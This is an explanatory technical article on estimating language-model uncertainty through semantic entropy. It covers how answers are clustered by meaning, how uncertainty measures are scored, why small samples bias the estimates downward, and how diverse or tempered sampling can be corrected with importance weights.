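# Diverse sampling for measuring the uncertainty of language models

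## How a language model's uncertainty is measured from its answers

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in small pieces, picking each piece at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The model is in one sense certain if ten runs all give the same answer in different words, and uncertain if they give six incompatible answers. Researchers express this uncertainty as a number, which they use to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, to decide when a system should decline to answer, or to pass a hard question on to a search engine or a person.

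In most of this work, the answers come from asking the model the same question repeatedly, which is ordinary sampling. Diverse sampling is any procedure that makes the answers differ more than repeated asking would. The argument for it is that most ordinary samples repeat the most probable answer, so they represent the other answers poorly. Judging this argument requires knowing what the uncertainty measure estimates, starting with how a model assigns a probability to an answer.

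### From tokens to answers

The small pieces are tokens: words or parts of words, often three or four characters long. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, each one conditional on the question and on the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

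Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Can" as the first token, 0.95 to "berra" as the next, and 0.8 to ending the answer there. The probability that it answers just "Canberra" is then 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.46.

Products like this shrink quickly as answers get longer. A thirty-token sentence in which every token has probability 0.9 has a probability of only 0.04, even though the model was fairly confident in each token. Many researchers therefore replace the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.9 in this case), which is called length normalisation. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar noted in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that this has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. The normalised values of all possible answers also no longer add up to 1.

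Temperature is a setting, T, that changes the token probabilities before a token is sampled. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, these become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2. The answers come from the model's own distribution only when T = 1.

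Strictly, ordinary sampling means drawing answers independently at temperature 1. Papers also call it multinomial, ancestral or i.i.d. sampling. Published experiments often differ from it slightly. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled at temperature 1 but chose each token only from the 50 most probable tokens and from the smallest group of tokens holding 90% of the probability. They also generated one extra answer at temperature 0.1 to estimate the model's best answer, and this was the answer they marked right or wrong.

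### Grouping answers by meaning

The model assigns these probabilities to strings of tokens, but for most purposes uncertainty should be measured over meanings. A model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain only about the wording. Counting the two sentences as different outcomes adds to the measured uncertainty, even though both give the user the same answer.

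Researchers usually group answers by meaning with an entailment model, a small language model that classifies the relation between two texts as entailment (one follows from the other), contradiction or neutral. Two answers belong to the same semantic cluster if each entails the other. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998", but not the reverse, so these two answers go into separate clusters. Farquhar and colleagues report such a case, about the broadcaster BSkyB, and count it as a failure because the split made the model look uncertain even though the exact day probably did not matter to the question. How finely the answers are divided affects every number computed from the clusters.

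Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, an entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters. They put the question before each answer because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. Their algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none match. The classifications agreed with hand labels about 93% and 95% of the time on 300 samples from each of two question sets. Mistakes can make the result depend on the order of the answers. If A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C, starting from A gives two clusters and starting from B gives one. Kuhn and colleagues found that this rarely mattered in practice.

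### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the model's probability distribution over semantic clusters. Write p(c) for the total probability of all the answers in cluster c. Then

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over the clusters. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). H is zero when one cluster holds all the probability, and for a given number of clusters it is greatest when they share the probability equally.

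Kuhn and colleagues, who proposed the measure, illustrated it with three answers to the question about France's capital, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", there are three clusters and the entropy is 0.94 nats. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the two Paris answers merge into a cluster of probability 0.9, and

H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33 nats.

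An entropy over strings would have stayed at 0.94.

Nobody can list every answer that a model might give, so p(c) has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose that ten answers to the Australian question include seven for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The estimated probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and H is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. Counting works because ordinary sampling returns each meaning roughly in proportion to its probability under the model. A meaning that doesn't appear in the sample counts as zero. If answers are drawn in any other proportions, they must be weighted before their shares can estimate the model's probabilities. The sample size also limits how large the estimate of H can be. With ten answers, the maximum is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, reached when all ten differ. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses five answers per question,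 so its maximum is 2.32 bits, or 1.61 nats.

The original paper estimated entropy slightly differently, which matters when comparing figures across papers. It averaged −ln p(c) over the clusters in the sample, counting each cluster once. That average equals the entropy only if clusters appear in it in proportion to their probability. For the two clusters in the Paris example, it gives (0.105 + 2.303) / 2, or 1.20 nats, whereas the definition gives 0.33. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, called the estimator improper because one can draw answers from a model but cannot draw clusters directly. They estimated the cluster probabilities first and then applied the formula, which predicted errors better in their tests. Farquhar and colleagues also weight each cluster by its probability. For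 models whose owners do not reveal token probabilities, they count answers, as in the Canberra example, and call this discrete semantic entropy.

### What the spread can mean

If a model splits its probability evenly between two meanings, semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether both answers are right or only one is. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, use the request "Name a way to measure the Hubble constant", the rate at which the universe expands. One answer relies on the brightness of certain stars and supernovae, another on time delays between the images of a distant quasar, and both are right. Farquhar and colleagues use the question of what the drug sotorasib targets, which the model sometimes answers correctly with KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly with KRAS G12D.

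Researchers call the uncertainty in the Hubble case aleatoric because it comes from the question, which has several right answers, and more training would not remove it. They call the uncertainty in the sotorasib case epistemic because the model lacks knowledge that more data could supply. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives a general introduction to the two terms.

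But a user often wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong. Either of the two Hubble answers would have been acceptable, despite the spread. A model can also give the same wrong answer on every run. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example of five wrong answers that share a meaning, so their semantic entropy is zero.

So semantic entropy measures the spread of one fixed model over meanings, whatever the cause of the spread. The literature obscures this a little by calling semantic entropy itself aleatoric. The label comes from a formula that Aichberger and colleagues carried over from work on classifiers and that Park and Cho adopted:

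total uncertainty = H(p) + average of KL(p ‖ p′)

Here p is the given model's distribution over clusters, and p′ is the distribution of another model that would also fit the training data. The average is over all such models, weighted by how well they fit, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from p′. Both papers call H(p) aleatoric and the KL term epistemic. But H(p) is the entropy of the given model, including its guesses. A poorly trained model that spreads its probability over invented ways of measuring the Hubble constant has a high H(p), and better training would lower it, so H(p) is not irreducible in the everyday sense. The KL term is hard to estimate for networks with billions of parameters. It would detect the situation that motivates *CoE* (2026), in which several models each have low semantic entropy but give different answers.

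Specialists disagree on how to define epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among plausible models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain plausible. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" with a finer classification. Describing semantic entropy simply as the spread of one model's answers avoids this disagreement.

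A model's "uncertainty boundary" for a given question is the line between the meanings to which it gives appreciable probability and those to which it does not. The term is informal, and no formula fixes what counts as appreciable. If the clusters have probabilities of 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, a threshold of 5% puts three of them inside the boundary and a threshold of 1% puts all five inside. Semantic entropy needs no threshold, since each cluster contributes according to its probability. Meanings near the boundary matter to the measurement because rare meanings add more entropy relative to their probability than common ones do. In this example, the cluster at 0.05 adds 0.15 nats, nearly as much as the 0.18 nats from the cluster at 0.80.

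### Scoring an uncertainty measure

The model's probabilities determine the true value of semantic entropy, but nobody can compute it exactly for free text. Papers usually test whether high uncertainty scores go with wrong answers, which is easier. Two measures of this are common, and an example with four questions is enough to show how both work.

| Question | Semantic entropy (nats) | Model's answer |
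|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | right |
| B | 0.33 | wrong |
| C | 0.69 | right |
| D | 1.05 | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. (Kuhn and colleagues swap right and wrong in the sentence that defines it.) There are four pairs of a wrong and a right answer here. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of them (B against A, D against A, D against C) and the lower score in one (B against C), so AUROC is 0.75. Scoring every wrong answer above every right one would give 1, and scoring at random would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every entropy by ten would leave it at 0.75. It therefore doesn't measure whether the scores are too high overall.

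The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) suits systems that may decline to answer. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a paper on turning sentences into graphs, describes the calculation. Answers are rejected one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and the average quality of the remaining answers is recorded at each step. The same procedure is repeated with a perfect ordering, which rejects the worst answers first, and with random rejection, which on average leaves the quality unchanged.

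| Answers rejected | Share right, rejecting by entropy | Share right, perfect ordering | Share right, random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.500 |

PRR is the gain of the uncertainty scores over random rejection, divided by the gain of a perfect ordering. Here it is (0.667 − 0.500) / (0.792 − 0.500) ≈ 0.57. A PRR of 0 means that rejecting answers by score is no better than rejecting them at random, and a negative PRR means that it is worse. Unlike AUROC, PRR works when quality is a matter of degree, as with translations and summaries.

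Real systems would rarely reject most of their answers, so researchers often stop the calculation early. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50% rejection, and *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) stops at 75%. On the four questions above, stopping at 75% (three rejections) gives the PRR of 0.57. Stopping at 50% lowers it to 0.25, because it leaves out the third rejection, at which the entropy ordering does as well as the perfect one. Using only four questions exaggerates the difference, but PRR values are comparable only when the cut-off is the same.

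Semantic entropy does reasonably well by these measures. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an early family of open models. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions, against 0.80 for length-normalised entropy over strings, and 0.77 against 0.75 on questions about a supplied passage. The number of clusters alone captured much of the signal. It gave an AUROC of 0.79 on the trivia set, where questions the model got wrong had 3.9 clusters on average and questions it got right had 1.9. Farquhar and colleagues published a larger test in *Nature* in 2024, covering 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings.

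Those results depend on the kind of question. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one that accepted any of several right answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one missing a detail needed to answer it. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several right answers. All sixteen uncertainty measures in the study scored lower on the questions with several right answers. This is because a model that divides its probability evenly among N valid answers has an entropy of ln N, even though every answer it gives is correct. Estimating the spread of answers more accurately can therefore raise AUROC or PRR only where a wider spread accompanies more errors.

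The measures failed in the opposite direction on questions with a missing detail. The models seldom asked for clarification and tended to stick to one reading, so uncertainty scores were lower than on questions the models simply got wrong. Ambiguity can also make the answers more varied, as when "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" draws both "anagram" and "dyslexia". *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives this example and reports that error rates rose clearly with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but much less on ambiguous ones. Adding information about ambiguity to the error predictor raised PRR by more than 0.10 for some measures. Semantic entropy was itself a poor detector of ambiguous questions, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56 on the three question sets tested, using answers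 from Llama-3.1-8B.

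## Why ordinary sampling misses answers, and how a biased sample is corrected

Most published semantic entropies are computed from about ten answers per question. A sample that small often misses meanings to which the model assigns substantial probability, which usually makes the computed entropy too low. Drawing more answers helps but takes more compute. Diverse sampling can find the missing meanings with fewer draws, but it produces answers in different proportions than the model would, so the researcher has to weight them to represent the model's distribution.

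### How often ten draws miss an answer

If a semantic cluster has probability p, one ordinary draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all N of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^N.

| Probability of the cluster | Missed by 5 draws | Missed by 10 draws | Missed by 20 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 33% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
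| 0.10 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 0.07 | 70% | 48% | 23% | 42 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |
| 0.03 | 86% | 74% | 54% | 99 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 299 |

A sample of ten answers will more likely than not miss a meaning that the model would give one time in twenty. Drawing more answers would help, but each one requires a full run of the model and must then be checked by the entailment model, so few studies draw enough to solve the problem. Aichberger and colleagues put typical sample sizes in the low double digits, rising to a few hundred only in studies with a great deal of computing power.

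Take a model that answers the question about Australia's capital with Canberra 90% of the time, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%, and that always words each answer in the same way. Its true semantic entropy is

H = −(0.90 ln 0.90 + 0.07 ln 0.07 + 0.03 ln 0.03) = 0.095 + 0.186 + 0.105 ≈ 0.39 nats.

If a researcher draws ten answers, all ten are Canberra in 35% of runs, which gives an estimated entropy of zero. In another 39%, nine answers are Canberra and one is another city, which gives 0.33 nats. In the remaining 26%, the estimate is at least 0.50 nats. Sydney, Melbourne or both are missing in 87% of runs.

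### Why the estimate is too low on average

All those runs average 0.29 nats, about a quarter below the true value, even though each city's share of the sample is right on average. Sydney's share, for example, is sometimes 0, sometimes 0.1 and occasionally 0.2 or more, which averages out to 0.07.

Entropy is not proportional to the shares. At its true probability, Sydney should add 0.19 nats. In a run where it appears once, it adds 0.23, which is only 0.04 too much. In almost half of runs it doesn't appear and adds nothing, which is 0.19 too little. On average, Sydney adds 0.13 nats. Every cluster's contribution is underestimated on average to some degree, because the curve −p ln p bends downward everywhere.

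Statisticians call the entropy computed directly from observed frequencies the plug-in estimate, and they have known about its downward bias since the 1950s. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, describe the cause in terms of missing mass, the total probability of everything absent from a sample. Its expected value for n draws is

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^n,

where the sum runs over all the clusters. For ten draws in the Australian example it is 0.07 × 0.484 + 0.03 × 0.737, or about 0.056. On average, then, the meanings absent from the sample hold 5.6% of the model's probability.

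The bias gets much worse when a question has many possible answers. McCabe and Huang ran a thousand simulations of ten draws from each of 72 known distributions. The plug-in estimate had a root-mean-square error of 0.33 nats when up to 10 outcomes were equally likely, and 1.39 nats when 20 to 50 were. Most of that larger error is unavoidable for this estimator. The entropy of 20 equally likely meanings is 3.00 nats and that of 50 is 3.91, but the estimate from ten draws can't exceed 2.30, so it is too low by at least 0.69 nats for 20 meanings and 1.61 for 50.

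Nobody knows the true distribution for a real language model, so the shortfall must be measured against a substitute. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) used the semantic entropy of 100 answers as the reference and measured how far estimates from ten answers were from it. (The "semantic alphabet size" is the number of different meanings a model could give in reply to a question.) The plug-in estimate was too low on average at the usual sample sizes. On HotpotQA, a set of questions with single answers, its mean squared error was between 0.47 and 0.72 for four models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. On BioASQ, a biomedical set in which a question can have up to 15 reference answers, the mean squared error was between 1.66 and 2.06, so a typical error was about 1.3 to 1.4.

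These figures include random error as well as bias, so they overstate the shortfall somewhat. But the reference also comes from a finite sample, so it is probably a little low. McCabe and colleagues found that each further batch of ten answers added little information well before the hundredth answer, so the reference is reasonable but not exact.

Estimating the cluster shares from the model's token probabilities instead of by counting made almost no difference to the bias. Token probabilities can improve the estimated relative shares of the clusters in the sample, but a cluster that isn't in the sample still gets a share of zero.

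### What statistics can repair without new answers

Ecologists have long had the same problem. A survey of insects in a forest misses rare species, so the diversity computed from it is too low. The usual remedy starts by counting the species that appeared exactly once. If there are many, the survey probably missed others altogether.

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is simply the number of such singletons divided by the sample size. The earlier sample of seven Canberras, two Sydneys and one Melbourne has one singleton in ten draws, so the estimated missing mass is 10%. The Chao–Shen estimator then makes two changes to the entropy formula:

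1. It shrinks every observed share by the estimated missing mass, so that 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09.
2. It divides each cluster's term by the chance that a cluster of that size would appear in ten draws at all. For the cluster at 0.09 that chance is 61%, so its term grows by more than half, and this makes up for similar clusters that did not appear.

The estimate rises from 0.80 to 1.00 nats. McCabe and colleagues replaced the Good–Turing figure with one that also uses the entailment model's scores, which reduced the error on BioASQ to between 0.72 and 0.82. The correction can overestimate when a very rare meaning turns up early, and they describe three questions on which it gave roughly ten times the reference value.

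To estimate the missing mass, McCabe and Huang guess a value, shrink the observed shares to make room for it, spread it over an estimated number of unseen clusters, and compute the missing mass that this distribution would produce on average. Their estimate is the guess that equals the computed value. In the simulations with 20 to 50 equally likely outcomes, this method cut the typical error from 1.39 to 0.49.

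None of these corrections helps when all ten answers agree. There are then no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero, and the Chao–Shen entropy is zero too. McCabe and Huang's estimator also reduces to the plug-in value. This is a serious limitation for language models. In the Australian example, all ten answers agree in 35% of runs, and the measurement is furthest below the truth in those runs.

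One way around this is to use the probability of each answer as well as the count. If ten draws all return a sentence whose probability is 0.6, up to 0.4 of the model's probability may lie on other meanings. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, built this into a Bayesian estimator, which starts from a prior belief about how many meanings a question has and how evenly the model divides its probability among them. The sampled answers then update that belief, and each meaning must have at least the total probability of its distinct sampled wordings. They report matching the AUROC of the estimators in Farquhar and colleagues with 59% as many samples, and getting a useful score from a single answer. But the estimator fills the gap with its prior, whose figures for the number of meanings come from other questions. It can allow for a missing answer to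 the Australian question, but finding out that the answer is Sydney requires getting the model to produce it.

More accurate entropy estimates also help less than one might hope in detecting errors. When McCabe and Huang tested the corrected estimators on five language models and six question sets, five of the estimators had a higher average AUROC than either standard version of semantic entropy. But those five differed from one another by less than 0.001, and a method that estimates only the number of meanings scored highest overall.

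### Which missing answers matter

A cluster with probability p contributes −p ln p to the entropy. It is worth searching for only if that contribution is large and ordinary sampling is likely to miss it. Multiplying the contribution by the chance that ten draws miss the cluster gives a rough measure of the entropy lost.

| Probability of the cluster | Contribution to entropy (nats) | Missed by 10 draws | Contribution × chance of missing |
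|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.361 | 3% | 0.010 |
| 0.10 | 0.230 | 35% | 0.080 |
| 0.06 | 0.169 | 54% | 0.091 |
| 0.03 | 0.105 | 74% | 0.078 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 90% | 0.042 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 99% | 0.007 |

The product is greatest at a probability of about 0.06. Ordinary sampling already finds clusters much more likely than that, and a cluster with a probability of 0.001 adds so little that finding it hardly changes the result. So diverse sampling helps mostly by finding moderately likely answers, roughly those with probabilities between 1% and 15%. A procedure that produces very unlikely answers wastes draws on meanings that should barely count.

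The one exception is an answer distribution with many rare meanings. If a hundred different meanings each have probability 0.001, together they hold 10% of the probability and contribute 0.69 nats of entropy. A sample of ten will find a few of them at most, whatever the sampling method. A statistical correction for missing mass suits this case better than a search.

### Weighting a biased sample

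Importance sampling is the standard way to draw from one distribution and estimate something about another. Call the model's own distribution p. The sampler draws from a proposal distribution q, which gives more probability to the answers that ordinary sampling tends to miss. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Draw N answers from q.
2. Give each answer y the importance weight w = p(y) / q(y). An answer that q produces too often gets a weight below 1, and one that q produces too seldom gets a weight above 1.
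3. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that they add up to 1.
4. Add up the normalised weights in each semantic cluster. The totals are the estimated cluster probabilities, and they go into the entropy formula in the usual way.

Suppose q gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne a probability of one third each, and three draws return one of each.

| Answer | p | q | Weight p/q | Normalised weight |
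|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.333 | 2.70 | 0.90 |
| Sydney | 0.07 | 0.333 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | 0.333 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Counting the three answers equally gives an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, nearly three times the true value. Using the weights gives the true value, 0.39 nats, from three draws, whereas ten ordinary draws usually fail to.

Step 3 makes this the self-normalised form of importance sampling, which Park and Cho use. Aichberger and colleagues omit that step and divide the weights by N instead. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) sets out both forms. Dividing by N gives estimates that are correct on average, but in any one sample the cluster probabilities may not add up to 1. If ten draws from q return four Canberras, three Sydneys and three Melbournes, dividing by N gives Canberra an impossible probability of 1.08, while the self-normalised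 form gives it 0.92. As *Importance Sampling with the Integrated Nested Laplace Approximation* (2021) notes, normalising introduces a slight bias but tends to make the estimates less variable.

Weighting still leaves some random error. In these ten draws, the corrected entropy is 0.32 nats instead of 0.39, because Canberra came up four times and an even split would give 3.3. The weights correct for the proportions that q produces in the long run, but any single sample differs from those proportions. Still, ten draws from q miss at least one of the three cities in only 5% of runs, compared with 87% for ordinary sampling.

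### Effective sample size

Weighted draws are generally worth less than the same number of ordinary ones, because a few heavy weights can dominate the result. The effective sample size expresses the loss as a number of draws. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) defines it through the ratio between the variance of the ordinary estimator and that of the weighted one. In practice people compute it from the weights alone:

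ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

This equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal, and 1 when one draw has all the weight. It is 4.7 for the ten draws above (four Canberras, three Sydneys, three Melbournes).

The three draws with one answer from each cluster have an effective sample size of only 1.2, yet they gave the entropy exactly. The formula for effective sample size relies on assumptions that fail here. The derivation in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats the quantity being averaged as unrelated to the weights, but in the Australian example the weight depends entirely on which city the answer names, and the cluster probabilities measure how likely each city is. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) warns more generally that the formula can differ substantially from the quantity it approximates. A low effective sample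 size is a good reason to look at the weights, since it means one or two answers determine most of the estimate, but it does not measure how many meanings the sampler found.

### What the proposal has to cover

Weighting works only for answers that q can produce. If q gives Melbourne a probability of zero, it will never be drawn, so weighting can't restore it. The remaining weights become 0.93 for Canberra and 0.07 for Sydney, with no sign that an answer is missing, and the entropy is 0.26 nats no matter how many answers the researcher draws.

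A proposal can also give an answer too little probability, which makes estimates from small samples unreliable. Suppose q gives Melbourne a probability of 0.001 and the model gives it 0.03. Each draw of Melbourne then has a weight of 30. Most samples of ten contain no Melbourne and underestimate its probability, while a few contain one and greatly overestimate it. These errors average out over many draws, but ten are too few. Park and Cho warn of high variance for this reason whenever q differs substantially from p. A good proposal therefore stays fairly close to the model's distribution. Aichberger and colleagues ask that it put probability on every semantic cluster that has substantial probability under the model, which is a weaker demand than covering every possible string.

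Common settings for ordinary sampling can fail to meet even this weaker requirement. In the Australian example, the three answers begin with different tokens, and "Can" alone holds 90% of the probability. With the 90% cut-off that Farquhar and colleagues used, the sampler would therefore always answer Canberra, no matter how many answers were drawn.

### What makes the example easy

Unlike real questions, the Australian example has only one wording for each meaning and a known sampling probability for each answer.

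If an answer has only one wording, the probability of the sentence is also the probability of its meaning. Real models can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose the 0.90 for Canberra consists of 0.45 for "Canberra" and 0.45 for dozens of longer sentences. Someone who collects one answer per city and looks up its probability gets 0.45, 0.07 and 0.03 instead of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. After normalising, the entropy is 0.59 nats, about 50% above the true value. If the Canberra answer is instead one of the longer sentences, with a probability of 0.01, the entropy is 0.86 nats and Canberra looks like the least likely of the three cities. Ciosek and colleagues build into their estimator the fact that the sampled wordings give only a lower limit on the probability of a meaning.

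Proper importance weights avoid the error, provided that q is the probability of drawing the exact wording. If all the wordings of the answer Canberra have a total q of one third, divided in the same proportions as under the model, then the wording "Canberra" has a q of 0.167 and a weight of 0.45 / 0.167 = 2.7. A longer sentence giving the same answer has a smaller p, but its q is smaller by the same factor, so its weight is also 2.7. The result therefore doesn't depend on which wording the sampler returns.

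The correction requires knowing q for whole answers. This is simple to calculate when the sampler changes the token probabilities by a fixed rule and draws at random, because multiplying the changed probabilities gives q just as multiplying the original ones gives p. Calculating q is harder when a procedure replaces a word in an earlier answer, or when the choice depends on all the answers so far. If a procedure lists answers deterministically, the ratio p/q has no meaning, so the estimate has to come from the probabilities of the listed answers alone. Neither p nor q is available for models whose owners do not reveal token probabilities.

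### Corrected and uncorrected samples

A corrected diverse sample and an ordinary sample both estimate the entropy of the model's distribution over meanings, which is 0.39 nats, and with enough draws both would reach it. They differ only in how many draws they need for an accurate estimate. Diverse sampling with weights can therefore be judged by how close its estimate comes to that of a very large ordinary sample.

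Without weights, a diverse sample estimates the entropy of q rather than the model's entropy. Counting the three cities equally gives 1.10 nats, a value that depends on how the researcher designed the sampler. Suppose that on a second question the model gives its three answers probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. A sampler that returns one of each answer yields 1.10 nats for both questions. With weights, the estimates are 0.39 nats for the Australian question and 1.10 nats for the second, so they distinguish a model that strongly prefers one answer from a model that is guessing.

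Uncorrected samples can still be useful for flagging errors, where only the order of the scores matters. In tests by McCabe and colleagues and by McCabe and Huang, a plain estimate of the number of meanings did as well as entropy or better. If a diverse sampler tends to find more alternatives on questions that a model gets wrong, the unweighted spread of its answers will be a good warning of errors. But experiments have to confirm this for the sampler and kind of question in use, and the unweighted spread still can't be used to say how uncertain the model is.

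Changing the prompt has a similar effect. A model asked for three different possible capitals of Australia will probably name Sydney, whatever probability it gives Sydney when asked for the capital directly. Without a correction, repeating the new prompt gives a more precise estimate of the distribution of answers to that prompt, not to the original question. With access to token probabilities, one could in principle correct the sample by weighting each answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the original question and q is its probability under the new prompt.

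Correcting a biased sample recovers the model's own distribution, even when that distribution is a poor guide to what the model might know. No sampler can remove this limit. After a model's initial training on text, developers usually add post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Suppose that before post-training a model gave three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, with an entropy of 1.03 nats, and that afterwards it gives them 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, with an entropy of 0.11 nats. A diverse sampler might find all three answers at once, but correct weights would still return 0.11 nats, because the calculation uses only the present model's probabilities.

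It is less certain how much post-training narrows the range of meanings in a model's answers. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compared models before and after post-training on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and story writing. Entropy generally fell, both per token and over whole outputs, though the amount depended heavily on the task. The paper measured entropy over strings, so part of the fall may reflect less varied wording. It also found that the association between per-token entropy and differences in meaning was nearly three times as strong after post-training, which suggests that more of the remaining variety was in meaning. Where post-training has concentrated a model on one answer, an uncorrected sample may still reveal the alternatives, but their shares in the sample come from the sampler and cannot show how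 probable they were under the model before post-training.

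## Raising the temperature and penalising repeated words

Two methods for making language models' outputs more varied were developed well before semantic entropy and are still standard comparisons. Raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be chosen. Diverse beam search generates several answers in parallel and penalises a token if another answer has already used it at the same position. Neither method accounts for meaning, so both can produce rewordings and nonsense as well as the answers that ordinary sampling missed.

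### What a higher temperature does to the next token

If Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne were the only possible answers to the Australian question, raising the temperature would work well. At T = 2 their probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 become 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12. Ten draws then miss at least one city in 36% of runs, compared with 87% at T = 1.

But a real model also gives a tiny probability to each of many thousands of other tokens. Suppose the first token is "Can" with probability 0.89, "Syd" with 0.07 and "Mel" with 0.03. Another 1,000 tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally, and most of them would begin a wrong or meaningless answer.

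| First token | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Syd | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Mel | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 others together | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

A temperature of 1.2 makes both of the other cities more likely, with little downside. At T = 2, Sydney is less likely than it was at T = 1, because the 1,000 improbable tokens now have 70% of the probability. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, which makes each improbable token's 0.00001 about 300 times larger but barely changes 0.89.

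The risk of drawing an improbable token grows with the length of the answer. If all ten tokens of an answer had this distribution, 90% of answers would avoid the improbable tokens at T = 1 and 54% would at T = 1.2. At T = 2 fewer than one in 100,000 would. The effect is smaller in real text, because many tokens are nearly certain once a word or phrase has begun. A cut-off also helps. If the sampler keeps only the 50 most probable tokens, the improbable ones get about 10% of the probability at T = 2 and Sydney gets 17%. However, weighting can't restore the answers that the cut-off excludes.

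### The exact weight and the usual shortcut

A tempered sample can be weighted back to the model's own distribution, because the sampler follows a fixed rule. At each step it draws a token with probability p^(1/T) / Z, where p is the model's probability for that token and Z is the sum of p^(1/T) over the whole vocabulary. Multiplying over the n tokens of an answer gives

q(answer) = p(answer)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

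so the importance weight is

w = p(answer) / q(answer) = p(answer)^(1 − 1/T) × Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ.

Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, weight each answer by p(answer)^(1 − 1/T) alone, without the Z terms, and then normalise the weights to add up to 1. Normalising cancels Z₁, because every answer starts from the same question, but not the later terms, which depend on the tokens already chosen and vary in number with the length of the answer. Above T = 1, every Z is at least 1, and it is larger where the model is less sure what comes next. Leaving out the Z terms therefore tends to give too little weight to long answers and to answers that could have continued in many ways.

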